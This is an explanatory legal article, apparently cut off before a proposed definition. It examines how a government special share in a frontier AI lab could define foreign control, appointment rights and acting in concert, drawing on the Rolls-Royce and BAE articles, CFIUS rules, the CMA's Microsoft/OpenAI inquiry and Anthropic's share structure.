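# Defining change of control and asset transfer in a government special share, so that a frontier AI lab's capability cannot be moved around the veto

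## What is a government special share, and why does its veto depend on definitions?

A special share, often called a golden share, is a share in a private company that a government holds to have a veto. It normally carries no ordinary vote or dividend, but its holder can refuse consent to a short list of acts, such as a foreign takeover or the sale of the main business. The British government used special shares in the 1980s to keep some say over the state-owned companies it was selling to private investors. *Golden Shares* (1987), a ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of proceedings in Parliament, lists twelve such companies, including British Telecom, Jaguar and the engine maker Rolls-Royce. A later answer, in Hansard (1996), lists nineteen and gives the nominal value of each share as £1.

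### How one share binds a company

A £1 special share gets its power from the company's constitutional document, not from its voting weight. This document, the "articles", is called the articles of association in the UK and the certificate of incorporation or charter in the US. The articles bind the company and its shareholders, but shareholders can rewrite them, in Britain by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. A veto that rested on the articles alone could therefore disappear at the next annual meeting.

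British drafters solved this with an ordinary rule about classes of share. A company with several classes cannot normally vary the rights of one class without its holders' consent. So the drafters created a class containing a single share, gave that share to a minister, and provided that any change to listed articles counts as a variation of its rights.

Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association*, for example, allow only a minister or someone acting for the Crown to hold the special share. A change to a listed article takes effect only with the holder's written consent, even if the other shareholders approve it unanimously. The articles control disposals (sales or other partings with assets) differently, by limiting the directors' powers. The board may not sell a material part of the group without the holder's prior written consent. The holder may attend and speak at general meetings but may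 not vote, and has no share in the profits. The *Articles of Association* (2025) of BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer, follow nearly the same pattern.

The government can use its veto only when a defined event, called a trigger, occurs, so the special share gives it no general authority over the company. Under the share, Rolls-Royce can borrow money or drop a product line without asking the government, because neither act is on the list of triggers. Whether a trigger has occurred depends on the wording of its definition.

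BAE's history shows how much the definition can matter. In 1985 the Trade and Industry Secretary, Norman Tebbit, assured Parliament that British Aerospace, as BAE was then called, would stay out of foreign hands. His answer in Hansard (1985) explained that foreign-held shares could not exceed 15% in total, and that the special share would prevent any amendment without the government's consent. BAE still has a £1 special share and a 15% limit, but the limit now applies to any one foreign person, or to foreign persons acting in concert, meaning that they cooperate under an agreement or understanding and so count as one. The company easily complies with that definition, although BAE Systems' *Individual foreign shareholding restrictions* puts the combined foreign holding at about 65%. The same share and percentage therefore no longer prevent majority foreign ownership. The change needed ministers'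 consent, so they presumably agreed to it, rather than the company evading the limit.

The Rolls-Royce drafters seem to have foreseen that changing a definition could weaken the veto. If the company proposes to alter its article of definitions, it must notify the minister, who has 20 business days to reply that the alteration harms the special share's rights. If the minister misses the deadline, he or she can no longer object, and the company may go ahead.

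### How it differs from investment review

Governments already screen individual deals. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can attach conditions to a deal or send it to the President, who can block it. The President may weigh any factors he thinks appropriate, and the courts may not review his finding that a threat exists. But the process can start only when there is a foreign investor and a transaction. A special share stays in force between deals and can cover acts in which no foreigner takes part, but only if its drafters anticipated and listed those acts.

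The first American golden share came out of a CFIUS review, as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in June 2025. Within months, the Trump administration had used it to stop the closure of a steelworks in Illinois. A *Harvard Law Review* piece, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, defends the golden share as more flexible than a traditional CFIUS agreement. Such an agreement typically draws bright lines in advance, whereas the holder of a golden share can wait for an actual proposal and hear the company's case. This is right about the decision to refuse a proposal, but much less so about the trigger that requires the company to ask for consent, because the trigger is also a bright line and the government has no discretion over whether it applies.

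### A stake that pays and a share that vetoes

In 2026 the American debate about government and frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, has mostly been about equity stakes. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed to the administration in 2025 that AI companies donate equity to seed a public fund that would pay citizens. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). About a month later, a report emerged that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the talks were very preliminary, the aim was for other labs to give similar stakes, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had held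 no such talks with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on June 18, would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as large models. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of every class of equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing holder's percentage. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed, and Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces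 Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* bases the $7 trillion figure on current company valuations. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

A 5% stake would give the government 5% of any dividend, but it would lose any vote in which the other 95% opposed it. Half the votes would be enough to block any motion that needs a majority, and Sanders does intend the commission to block decisions. But votes only matter on questions that come before the shareholders or the board, and management may not need approval from either to license a model to a business partner. A special share pays nothing, but it can let the government veto such a licence if the company's articles list licensing among the decisions that need its consent.

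Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, divides the question the same way, asking which forms of ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. These goals may conflict. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* points to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and the state's dependence on them has held back its own climate policy. Axios raised a similar worry about OpenAI, that a government that owned part of the company would have a financial interest in its own decision on whether to limit the release of a model. A special share with no claim on profits avoids that conflict but gives the public no financial return.

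The term "golden share" is used for more than one instrument. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses it for a partial equity stake, and argues from the record of state ownership that such stakes bring stagnation and cronyism. That argument concerns a different instrument from the government's special share in Rolls-Royce.

No American frontier lab appears to have issued a special share to a government. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate from June 2026 that the Trump administration held interests in roughly 20 private companies, through equity, warrants and golden shares. The companies he names are in minerals, chips and quantum computing, and he describes AI as next on the list. It is less clear whether Chinese labs have issued special shares.

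### What a lab has that can leave

A frontier lab's capability consists of the weights, code, data, know-how, staff and computing power that let it build and run frontier models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The code takes up far less space and the training data takes up more, but both are also files. Know-how, such as which mixtures of data worked and which training runs failed and why, is partly in documents and partly in people's heads. An engineer who takes it to a new employer does not remove it from the old one.

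Staff and computing power are harder to duplicate, since an engineer or a chip can work in only one place at a time. But the lab does not own its engineers, and a newcomer with money can rent chips.

When a company sells a shipyard, or the works where Rolls-Royce builds reactors for submarines, it no longer has the asset. The loss shows in the accounts, in the land register and at the site itself. A drafter with that kind of asset in mind can reasonably assume that this is true of any transfer. But a lab that sends a copy of its weights abroad still has its weights. It can serve the same customers with the same model the next morning, and its net assets have not fallen. If it charged a fee, they have risen. In everyday speech, the lab has probably not made a disposal.

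A rival that obtains a lab's model weights, rents chips and hires a few dozen of the people who trained the model has most of what made the lab worth protecting, and it may never have bought a share. The weights alone are less useful, because the recipient needs computers to run the model and people to improve it. The field also moves so fast that a copied model may lose much of its value within a year.

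### The sample clause and the sample lab

It helps to try each of these routes on one clause and one company. The sample clause below imitates UK practice, but it is invented and no company has adopted it.

> Without the prior written consent of the Special Shareholder:
>
> (1) no foreign person, and no group of foreign persons acting in concert, may hold 15 per cent or more of the votes in the Company;
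>
> (2) neither the Company nor any company it controls may make a disposal of 25 per cent or more of the group's net assets or of its average profits over the last three financial years;
>
> (3) no change to this clause shall take effect.

Limb (1) follows the ownership articles of Rolls-Royce and BAE. Limb (2) simplifies Rolls-Royce's test for disposals. The original test also depends on the price the buyer pays and applies separately to the nuclear business. Limb (3) is the self-protection provision in both companies' articles. The clause leaves "disposal", "foreign person" and "acting in concert" undefined to show what each definition adds.

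The sample lab is also invented. It has net assets of $60 billion, mostly cash and computers. It has expensed every training run in the year it spent the money, as companies commonly do with research, so its accounts carry the weights at zero. It has made a loss in each of the last three years. Such losses are plausible. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic, then on course for its first profitable quarter, was a partial exception.

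Under limb (2), the lab needs consent to sell $15 billion worth of computers, a quarter of its $60 billion in net assets, although any rival with enough money could order the same machines from the same supplier. If the lab sells its best model outright, including the weights, and keeps no copy, the sale accounts for 0% of its net assets, so that half of the test does not require consent. The profits half does not help either, because the lab's average profit is negative and a quarter of a negative number is not a workable threshold.

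## How do existing special shares define ownership and control?

Article 54 of Rolls-Royce's articles and Article 33 of BAE's both begin with the "cardinal principle" that the company should stay under United Kingdom control. Neither article defines control of the company, and each relies instead on the 15% cap. The protection therefore depends on how the articles count votes and whom they treat as foreign.

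### The 15% cap

A foreign person breaches the Rolls-Royce cap on reaching 15% of the votes, but breaches the BAE cap only on exceeding 15%. The sample clause follows Rolls-Royce, so a holding of exactly 15% needs consent.

Both articles count "interests" in shares, a term from the UK rules on disclosing large shareholdings. An investor therefore cannot avoid the cap by registering its shares in a bank's name. BAE's version also covers some informal understandings about how to vote.

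Some holdings do not count towards the cap. Both companies can ignore shares with no present right to vote, unless the directors decide to include them. BAE also leaves out shares that trustees hold for employees, and interests a person holds only as a trustee of a registered UK charity, unless most of the trustees are foreign. These exceptions probably do little harm at an arms manufacturer, but at a lab a charitable foundation may hold much of the power. Under BAE's wording, the stake of a foundation with four foreign trustees out of nine would not count.

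Rolls-Royce and BAE both ban holdings above the cap outright, and their directors enforce the ban by forcing a sale. Rolls-Royce's board may also treat any shareholder who has notified it of a stake of 3% or more as foreign, "in its absolute discretion" and without giving reasons. BAE's directors can relax Article 33 without a shareholder vote by making regulations that the minister approves, but those regulations cannot lower the cap below 15%. Ministers can therefore agree to loosen the cap quickly, but tightening it would require a change to the articles.

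### When a British company counts as foreign

Both articles treat an individual as foreign if he or she has neither British citizenship nor one of a few related statuses. A company is foreign unless it is incorporated in the UK and has its main place of business and central management there. The definition also covers foreign governments.

The harder case is a British company with foreign owners. Both articles call such a company a "Corporation under Foreign Control", and both use the same pair of tests:

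- a third or more of its directors are foreign, or are accustomed to follow foreigners' instructions;
- foreign individuals or foreign companies hold more than 30% of its votes.

Rolls-Royce's drafters joined the tests with "and". BAE's joined them with "or".

Suppose a UK holding company has five directors, one of them foreign, and foreign investors hold 35% of its votes. It fails the votes test, because 35% is more than 30%, but passes the directors test, because fewer than a third of its directors are foreign. It would count as foreign under BAE's definition but not under Rolls-Royce's. If it bought 20% of each manufacturer, BAE's directors would have to make it sell down to 15%. It could keep its Rolls-Royce shares unless Rolls-Royce's board used its discretion to treat it as foreign.

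The "and" in Rolls-Royce's definition leaves a wide gap. Ten unrelated foreign investors could each own 10% of a UK company with an all-British board, and the company would still count as British as long as its directors did not take foreign instructions. But those investors could vote in a new board whenever enough of them wanted to.

BAE's "or", by contrast, makes the definition too broad. About 65% of BAE's shares are foreign-owned, so BAE itself would almost certainly count as foreign under its own article. Under a flat ban, such a broad definition forces investors who pose no obvious threat to sell. Under the sample clause, they only have to ask for consent, so a lab's drafter would do better to copy BAE's definition. The drawback is more requests from ordinary British fund managers that have foreign shareholders.

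### The total limit that BAE dropped

By 2002, BAE's limit on all foreign holdings combined had risen from 15% to 49.5%. On 26 March, BAE Systems (2002) announced that the Trade and Industry Secretary had agreed to remove the limit. Foreign investors had held 48.79% of the shares the day before, so further foreign purchases of less than 1% would have required the company to tell some holders to sell. Shareholders were due to vote on the change on 3 May, and BAE's articles record an amendment on that date.

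The total limit was flawed because a foreign fund could breach it by buying a few shares on the stock exchange if other foreigners had already bought enough. But the individual cap does not limit foreigners' combined holdings. Four unconnected foreign holders with 14.9% each would have 59.6% of the votes, and none would breach it.

In 2002, ministers agreed to drop the provisions for a government-appointed director as well as the total limit. They also agreed to replace a rule that all executive directors be British with one requiring a simple majority of the board to be British, including the chief executive and any executive chairman. BAE's special share still protects the citizenship rules for directors but not the rules on who appoints them, presumably because in an ordinary company whoever controls the votes can appoint the directors.

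### Defining control by what an investor can decide

CFIUS uses a functional definition of control. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines it as the power to decide "important matters" affecting a company, whether or not the holder uses that power. The power can come from votes, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or "a special share". CFIUS might therefore find that a foreign government with a special share in an American lab controls the lab.

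The regulation lists ten such matters, and several readily apply to a lab. These include the transfer or lease of principal assets, "tangible or intangible", even in the ordinary course of business, as well as significant contracts, the rules for handling non-public technical information, and the hiring or dismissal of staff with access to critical technology. Under this definition, a foreign cloud company could control a lab with far less than 15% of the votes if its contract let it decide who could see the lab's model weights.

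Some rights do not amount to control by themselves. An investor may, for example, have the power to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, or the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. The regulation's worked examples show how rights and percentages combine. Limb (1) of the sample clause gives a different answer in three of these four:

| Foreign investor's position | Control under the CFIUS definition? | Consent needed under limb (1)? |
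|---|---|---|
| 7% of votes, plus a right to terminate significant contracts | Yes | No |
| 9%, plus vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes | No |
| 13%, plus one of seven directors and standard minority protections | No | No |
| 20%, with an irrevocable agreement to stay passive and two standard protections | No | Yes |

More than one person can have control at the same time. For example, a fund has a general partner with 2% and two limited partners with 49% each. If the general partner alone decides everything important, only the general partner has control. If each limited partner can also veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards, all three have control.

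American regulators still use percentages for some purposes. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets a threshold of 25% of the votes, which helps determine when certain investors with foreign-government owners must file with CFIUS. A percentage suits a filing duty because investors need to know in advance whether they have to file.

### The British scale, applied to Microsoft and OpenAI

British merger law recognises three levels of control. Material influence lets an investor affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control lets it determine that policy, and a controlling interest gives it full legal control. Moving up from one level to the next can count as a merger. According to *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, a 25% holding generally gives material influence, and a smaller one can do so when combined with,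 for example, a board seat.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law, applied the scale to a frontier lab in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, having committed more than $13 billion since 2019. Its votes covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, and it had no right to appoint a director. Microsoft's influence came mainly from OpenAI's dependence on its money and computing power, and from its exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property.

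The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. In between, Microsoft had announced it was hiring Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. The CMA concluded that he might not have returned without this support. But Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition in which most employees threatened to leave. The CMA therefore judged that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them.

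The CMA reached a similar view of the partnership as a whole, finding that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, made deals with third parties and, in January 2025, won more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Because Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control, the CMA had no jurisdiction over the partnership in its current form.

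Microsoft had acquired material influence with its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, as it acknowledged during the inquiry. The CMA did not investigate at the time because the AI sector was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By 2023 it was too late to review that step. The billions Microsoft invested later left it at the same level of the scale, so they created no new right of review. A special share that copied the scale would have the same weakness, since an investor could gradually gain a great deal of influence without reaching the next level.

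The inquiry also took almost 15 months, and the companies renegotiated important terms during it. The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so the distinction is a poor basis for a clause that requires a lab's directors to decide, before they sign a contract, whether they need the government's consent. CFIUS's list of important matters would be easier to use, because directors can read a draft contract and see whether it lets the other side veto the budget or dismiss the head of research.

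The British government has proposed a closed list of criteria for material influence, according to Willkie, which would make the test more predictable. Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, notes that fixed factors would limit the CMA's discretion. A closed list would help companies that want to comply, but it would also help investors that want influence without review, because they could negotiate for rights that are not on the list.

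### Where votes do not show who chooses the board

At Anthropic, holding a majority of the votes does not bring control of the board. The company listed on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the Class T stock and elects a majority of the directors, currently four of the seven. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them. Employees have a fifth class, which carries votes only on limited matters.

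Suppose Anthropic had the sample clause and a foreign fund began buying Class A shares. Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes, so the fund would need about 30% of them to reach the 15% cap. Even then it would have little power, because the founders could outvote every public shareholder combined. If the Class T stock passed to a foreign holder, that holder could choose most of the board. But Class T stock has no vote on general matters, so the holder would probably have 0% of the votes under limb (1). BAE's wording probably wouldn't cover the transfer either, since Article 33 applies only to shares that can vote at general meetings.

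A foreign fund's share of the votes could also rise without any purchase. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. A fund with 20% of the Class A shares would then go from just under 10% of the votes to 20%. Its influence would rise in a similar way on a single vote if most of the founders could not agree, because the Class F votes would then split in the same proportions as the public's.

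Who elects Anthropic's directors has changed before. When the trust began, it could elect one of five directors, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a planned rise to two and then three. The increases depended on time and funding milestones, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The schedule could thus give the trust a majority of the board without anyone selling a share. The listing changed who elects the other directors. Shortly before it, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders now control the election of all three.

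It is not obvious who has final authority over Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), describes how this could happen. One of the trust's four seats is "designated", and the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the decision to an employee vote. That director and the founders' three would form a four-director majority. Under the CFIUS definition, the founders and the trust might well both have control.

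OpenAI has a simpler structure with the same problem. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints and removes every director. If foreigners became a majority of the foundation's board, they would control those appointments without any change in OpenAI's shareholders.

### Should a change in appointment rights be a trigger?

A cap on votes protects the board only where votes elect the board, and at these two labs they largely do not. There is therefore a good case for limb (1) to also require consent before a foreign person gains the power to appoint or remove half or more of the directors, or to block their appointment. This requirement would have to cover a change in who controls the trust, foundation or founders' company that holds the power. An existing holder could still replace one director with another without consent.

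Such a trigger would be awkward to operate because a company can ask for consent before it amends its charter, but not before an event such as a founder's death. For such events, the clause could suspend the new appointment rights and leave the existing directors in office until the government replied.

A more serious objection is that the clause could make Anthropic's trust less independent. Anthropic set up the trust so that people without a financial interest would choose most of the board. A government that could refuse changes to the trust would have some leverage over who the trustees are, and through them over the lab's safety decisions. Limiting the trigger to foreign persons reduces this risk. If the clause covered everyone, the 2026 listing itself would have needed the government's consent, and it could have demanded unrelated concessions in return.

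The limit again depends on who counts as foreign. If the seven founders have equal votes in their company, three foreign founders would hold 43% of the votes, making the company foreign under BAE's 30% test, but two would hold only 29%. The new trigger would not have applied to Microsoft's position at OpenAI in 2025, because Microsoft had no power to appoint or remove OpenAI's directors.

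## When do several small investors count as one?

Suppose four foreign funds each buy 6% of the votes in the sample lab. Each is well below the 15% cap in limb (1), but together they hold 24%. If holders of 70% of the votes turn out for a meeting, the four funds cast 34% of the votes there, enough to defeat any resolution that needs a three-quarters majority.

Limb (1) adds the four holdings together only if the funds are "acting in concert", a term the sample clause does not define. A drafter could borrow a definition, mostly from takeover and disclosure rules, but whether the four funds are acting in concert depends on which definition is used.

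### The Takeover Code and its 30% threshold

The main British definition of acting in concert is in the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6* (2022), part of the Takeover Code, which governs bids for British public companies. People act in concert if they cooperate, under an agreement or understanding that can be informal and unwritten, to gain or consolidate control of a company or to defeat a bid for it. But the Code defines control as 30% of the votes, so four funds that cooperate with 24%, and plan to buy no more, can argue that they are not seeking control. A lab that combined this definition with a 15% cap would leave a gap between 15% and 30%, in which cooperating investors could argue that they don't count as one.

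The Code also lists relationships in which the Panel presumes that people act in concert unless they show otherwise. Three of them matter most for a lab:

- a company, any company it controls or that controls it, and any other company under the same control, where control means 30% of the votes or a majority of the equity;
- two companies, if one has 30% or more of the equity in the other, even without votes;
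- shareholders in a private company who remain shareholders when it lists on the stock market.

For the first two, "company" includes individuals, trusts and partnerships. Voting stakes are not diluted down a chain of ownership. If a state has 30% of the votes in a holding company, which has 30% of the votes in a fund, the Panel presumes that the state controls the fund. Equity stakes are multiplied at each step, as the Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the Definition of "Acting in Concert" and Related Matters* (2022) explains, so 30% of 30% counts as 9%, well below the threshold.

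Until February 2023, the main presumption that companies in a group were acting in concert started at a 20% equity stake. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. If both companies had bought shares in a third lab, they would have been presumed to be acting in concert under the old rule, but not under the current one.

Many British start-ups define "acting in concert" by reference to the Takeover Code. The model articles of the British Private Equity & Venture Capital Association, for example, give the term its meaning in the Code, as amended from time to time. If a special share did the same, the Panel could loosen the government's veto without the government's consent, because limb (3) prevents changes to the clause but not to the Code. The Code is still changing. According to Reed Smith's *UK Takeover Panel consultation* (2026), the Panel proposed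 in July to state that a shareholder who agrees to follow the board's recommendations on appointing or removing directors will normally be acting in concert with the directors. A lab might ask foreign investors for this same promise to keep them passive.

Borrowing the Code's definition also doesn't bring in the Panel, which decides doubtful cases under the Code, so the lab's articles would have to name someone else to decide them.

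### What BAE adds to the disclosure rules

Rolls-Royce and BAE take their definition of an interest from the disclosure rules known as DTR 5. The Financial Conduct Authority's *DTR 5.2 Acquisition or disposal of major proportions of voting rights* sometimes requires an investor to count another holder's votes as its own, for example when an agreement obliges them to vote together on "a lasting common policy" towards the company's management. If the four funds signed a five-year contract to vote together on the board and its strategy, each would count 24%. If they agreed to combine for a single vote, each would probably count only 6%, even if that vote replaced the whole board. Each would also count only 6% if they had an unwritten understanding that obliged nobody.

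Rolls-Royce's articles add nothing to this test, because they do not treat a loose understanding between investors as an interest, even if the board can prove it exists. The board can act on an interest that a foreign person merely "appears" to have, but that helps only when the facts are unclear.

Copying the Rolls-Royce wording would also cause a problem for a private lab, because the wording counts only interests that help decide whether an investor must notify the company under DTR 5. The FCA's *DTR 5.1 Notification of the acquisition or disposal of major shareholdings* covers only companies whose shares trade on a regulated market, so nobody has to notify an unlisted lab. The lab's articles should therefore apply the rules as if the lab were listed.

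Under Article 33(G) of BAE's articles, which is much broader, an investor has an interest in someone else's shares if an agreement gives it any right to control, influence or take part in how the holder votes, keeps or sells them. An "agreement" includes an informal understanding and need not be part of a plan to gain control, so the article can cover investors who aren't seeking the 30% of votes that the Takeover Code treats as control. If the four funds have promised each other to vote the same way, each has an interest in all 24%. They normally have 21 days to sell down to 15%, and the shares named in the directors' notice carry no votes in the meantime.

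A right under an agreement that is not legally binding, however, counts only if the agreement "involves mutuality in the undertakings, expectations or understandings of the parties". Suppose three of the funds let the fourth know that they will follow its lead. If the fourth has promised nothing and the others expect nothing in return, the understanding is not mutual, and each fund still counts as holding 6%. If the others expect the fourth to back their candidate for the board next year, the understanding is probably mutual, and the fourth counts as holding 24%.

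The mutuality condition prevents a respected investor from breaching the cap just because others have told it they will vote the same way. But a state's influence over investors is often one-sided, as when a ministry hints at what it wants and fund managers who depend on its goodwill comply. A lab's articles could drop the condition where one party is a government or a government-controlled company.

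BAE's article also covers investors who will not answer questions. If the directors make reasonable enquiries and still cannot tell whether a person has an interest in certain shares, that person is deemed to have one. But the directors may presume without enquiry that nobody is over the limit until they have reason to believe otherwise, and directors who need an investor's money have little reason to start asking.

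### The American tests

Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires investors to disclose holdings of more than 5% of a class of a public company's shares. The section treats two or more people as one if they act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of securities, according to Thompson Coburn's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed to define such groups more fully in its rules, but issued guidance instead.

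Under the SEC's guidance in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), shareholders can form a group without a written or express agreement. But they do not form one merely by exchanging views, meeting management together or announcing how they will vote. They may form one if a large investor tips off others that it is about to disclose its stake, intending them to buy, and they do. The SEC had proposed a stricter rule that would have made anyone who bought after such a tip part of the group. It dropped that rule, along with proposed safe harbours for talks among institutional investors, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023).

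The American test is broad because meeting it usually leads to a disclosure filing, not a forced sale. A drafter should be careful about using it for a veto, since investors who negotiate a private funding round together are arguably acting as a group to acquire shares.

CFIUS sets no fixed percentage for investors who act together. Its definition of control, in eCFR's § 800.208, includes "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert", so the four funds would have control if their arrangement let them decide the lab's important matters. When several foreign investors hold stakes, CFIUS also considers whether they are related and whether they belong to the same foreign state's government.

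The table below applies the three British tests to the four funds, assuming that they do not plan to go above 24%.

| What links the four funds | Rolls-Royce | BAE | Takeover Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding long-term agreement to vote together | Counts as one | Counts as one | Probably separate |
| Informal promise to each other to vote alike | Separate | Counts as one | Probably separate |
| Three follow the fourth and expect nothing back | Separate | Separate | Probably separate |
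| One state controls all four, with no known contact between them | Probably counts as one | Probably counts as one | Presumed to be one |
| Same funding round, no agreement about votes | Separate | Separate | Separate, but presumed to be one if the lab lists |

### Several funds from one state

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. According to its announcement, one of the two lead investors was GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves. Temasek, which Singapore's finance minister owns, also took part. The round bought only about 8% of the company, so no state could have reached 15% through it. But it shows that two investors from one state can hold shares in the same lab.

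Rolls-Royce and BAE might not need to show that such investors cooperate. The FCA's guidance requires a parent to add the holdings of undertakings it controls to its own, with some exemptions, so a state that controlled all four funds would itself have 24%. The result is less certain if the state owns the funds but has given up the right to direct their votes.

The Takeover Panel usually starts by treating a government as the parent of every fund it owns, and presumes that they all act in concert. A fund can ask to be separated from the rest. According to the Takeover Panel, the relevant factors include whether the fund:

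- is an independent legal entity with its own investment mandate and governance;
- has separate management from the government and its other funds;
- operates separately from them.

GIC and Temasek would have a reasonable case for separate treatment on these factors. Separate treatment may be right in a takeover, where the main concern is fairness between shareholders. It is less safe for a special share, because a government that leaves its funds alone in ordinary times could still give them instructions in a crisis. The drafter of a special share could therefore treat all investors owned or controlled by one state as a single investor, without allowing them to argue otherwise. A friendly state's funds could still invest with the consent of the government holding the special share.

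### Pooled vehicles

Investors also buy into AI labs through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), which are companies or partnerships that exist to hold a single investment. In August 2025 OpenAI warned investors about firms selling exposure to its shares through SPVs without its permission. A lab sees the SPV's name on its share register but may not know who supplied the money.

If one manager runs all four vehicles and decides how they vote, they fairly clearly count as one investor. Both the FCA's guidance and the Takeover Code attribute the votes to the manager, who has 24%.

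The harder case is one foreign state that supplies 90% of the money for four vehicles with four British managers. The FCA's guidance does not treat investors in a pooled fund as holders of the shares it owns if they cannot control the votes. Under the Rolls-Royce wording, the state's holding would probably count as 0%. But the Takeover Code treats an interest in a fund like equity in a company, so the Takeover Panel would presume that the state was acting in concert with each of the four vehicles. Private-equity and legal groups objected that such investors are passive by definition. The Panel replied that the investors still gain if the fund does well, which gives them a reason to act in its interests.

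The 30% threshold makes this presumption easy to avoid. A state with 30% of each vehicle has an economic interest in 7.2% of the lab, and the Panel would link it to all 24% of the votes. With 29% of each, its economic interest is almost the same, 6.96%, but the presumption does not apply. A state can also avoid the presumption by adding another vehicle to the chain, because outside a bid by a new company, the Panel counts an investor's indirect interest only if every link is at least 30%. A lab's drafter might do better to set a lower threshold and add up the state's interests across all the vehicles.

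### Suppliers that invest in the same lab

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If the sample lab were British and made a similar deal, both investors would be foreign.

The two companies would probably still count separately under all three British tests. Announcing a deal together does not give either company a right over the other's votes, and neither owns 30% of the other. Both have an interest in the lab buying more computing power, as do many companies that sell chips or cloud services, so a definition based on common commercial interests would link most of the industry. CFIUS's list of important matters deals better with the leverage suppliers gain from their contracts.

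### Who should have to prove it?

The Takeover Panel puts the burden of proof on investors because having to prove actual cooperation in every case would be "unworkable in practice". A lab's directors would find it even harder to prove than the Panel does, since they can hardly demand a foreign fund's private messages. The Panel is also right to be wary of simple denials. Until 2023, it let private-equity firms rebut the presumption for some companies they part-owned by giving a set of written confirmations. It ended this practice because the presumptions would have no purpose if a promise not to cooperate were enough.

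The objection is that ordinary investors in a funding round look like a group, because they buy on the same day and the same terms, usually after one lead investor has negotiated the price. In American start-ups they normally also sign a voting agreement, which commits them to elect certain directors and to support an approved sale of the company. Suppose ten unconnected foreign funds each bought 2% of a lab and signed such an agreement. Under BAE's wording, each could have an interest in all 20%. The directors would then have to make them sell, and few funds would invest under that condition.

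The Takeover Panel faces a similar problem when a private company lists. It presumes that all the existing shareholders act in concert, then releases most of them. Passive institutions, employees and holders of tiny stakes can usually rebut the presumption, but founders and members of a core group with continuing influence usually cannot. Since February 2026, a company listing under the Code must also disclose any controlling shareholders and concert parties expected to hold 30% or more, according to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*. This works for a listing, which happens once and takes months to prepare, but a lab may raise money several times a year, and reviewing every investor each time would be slow.

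It seems better to presume cooperation only where investors have a lasting link, such as a common owner or manager. A definition for the sample clause might read:

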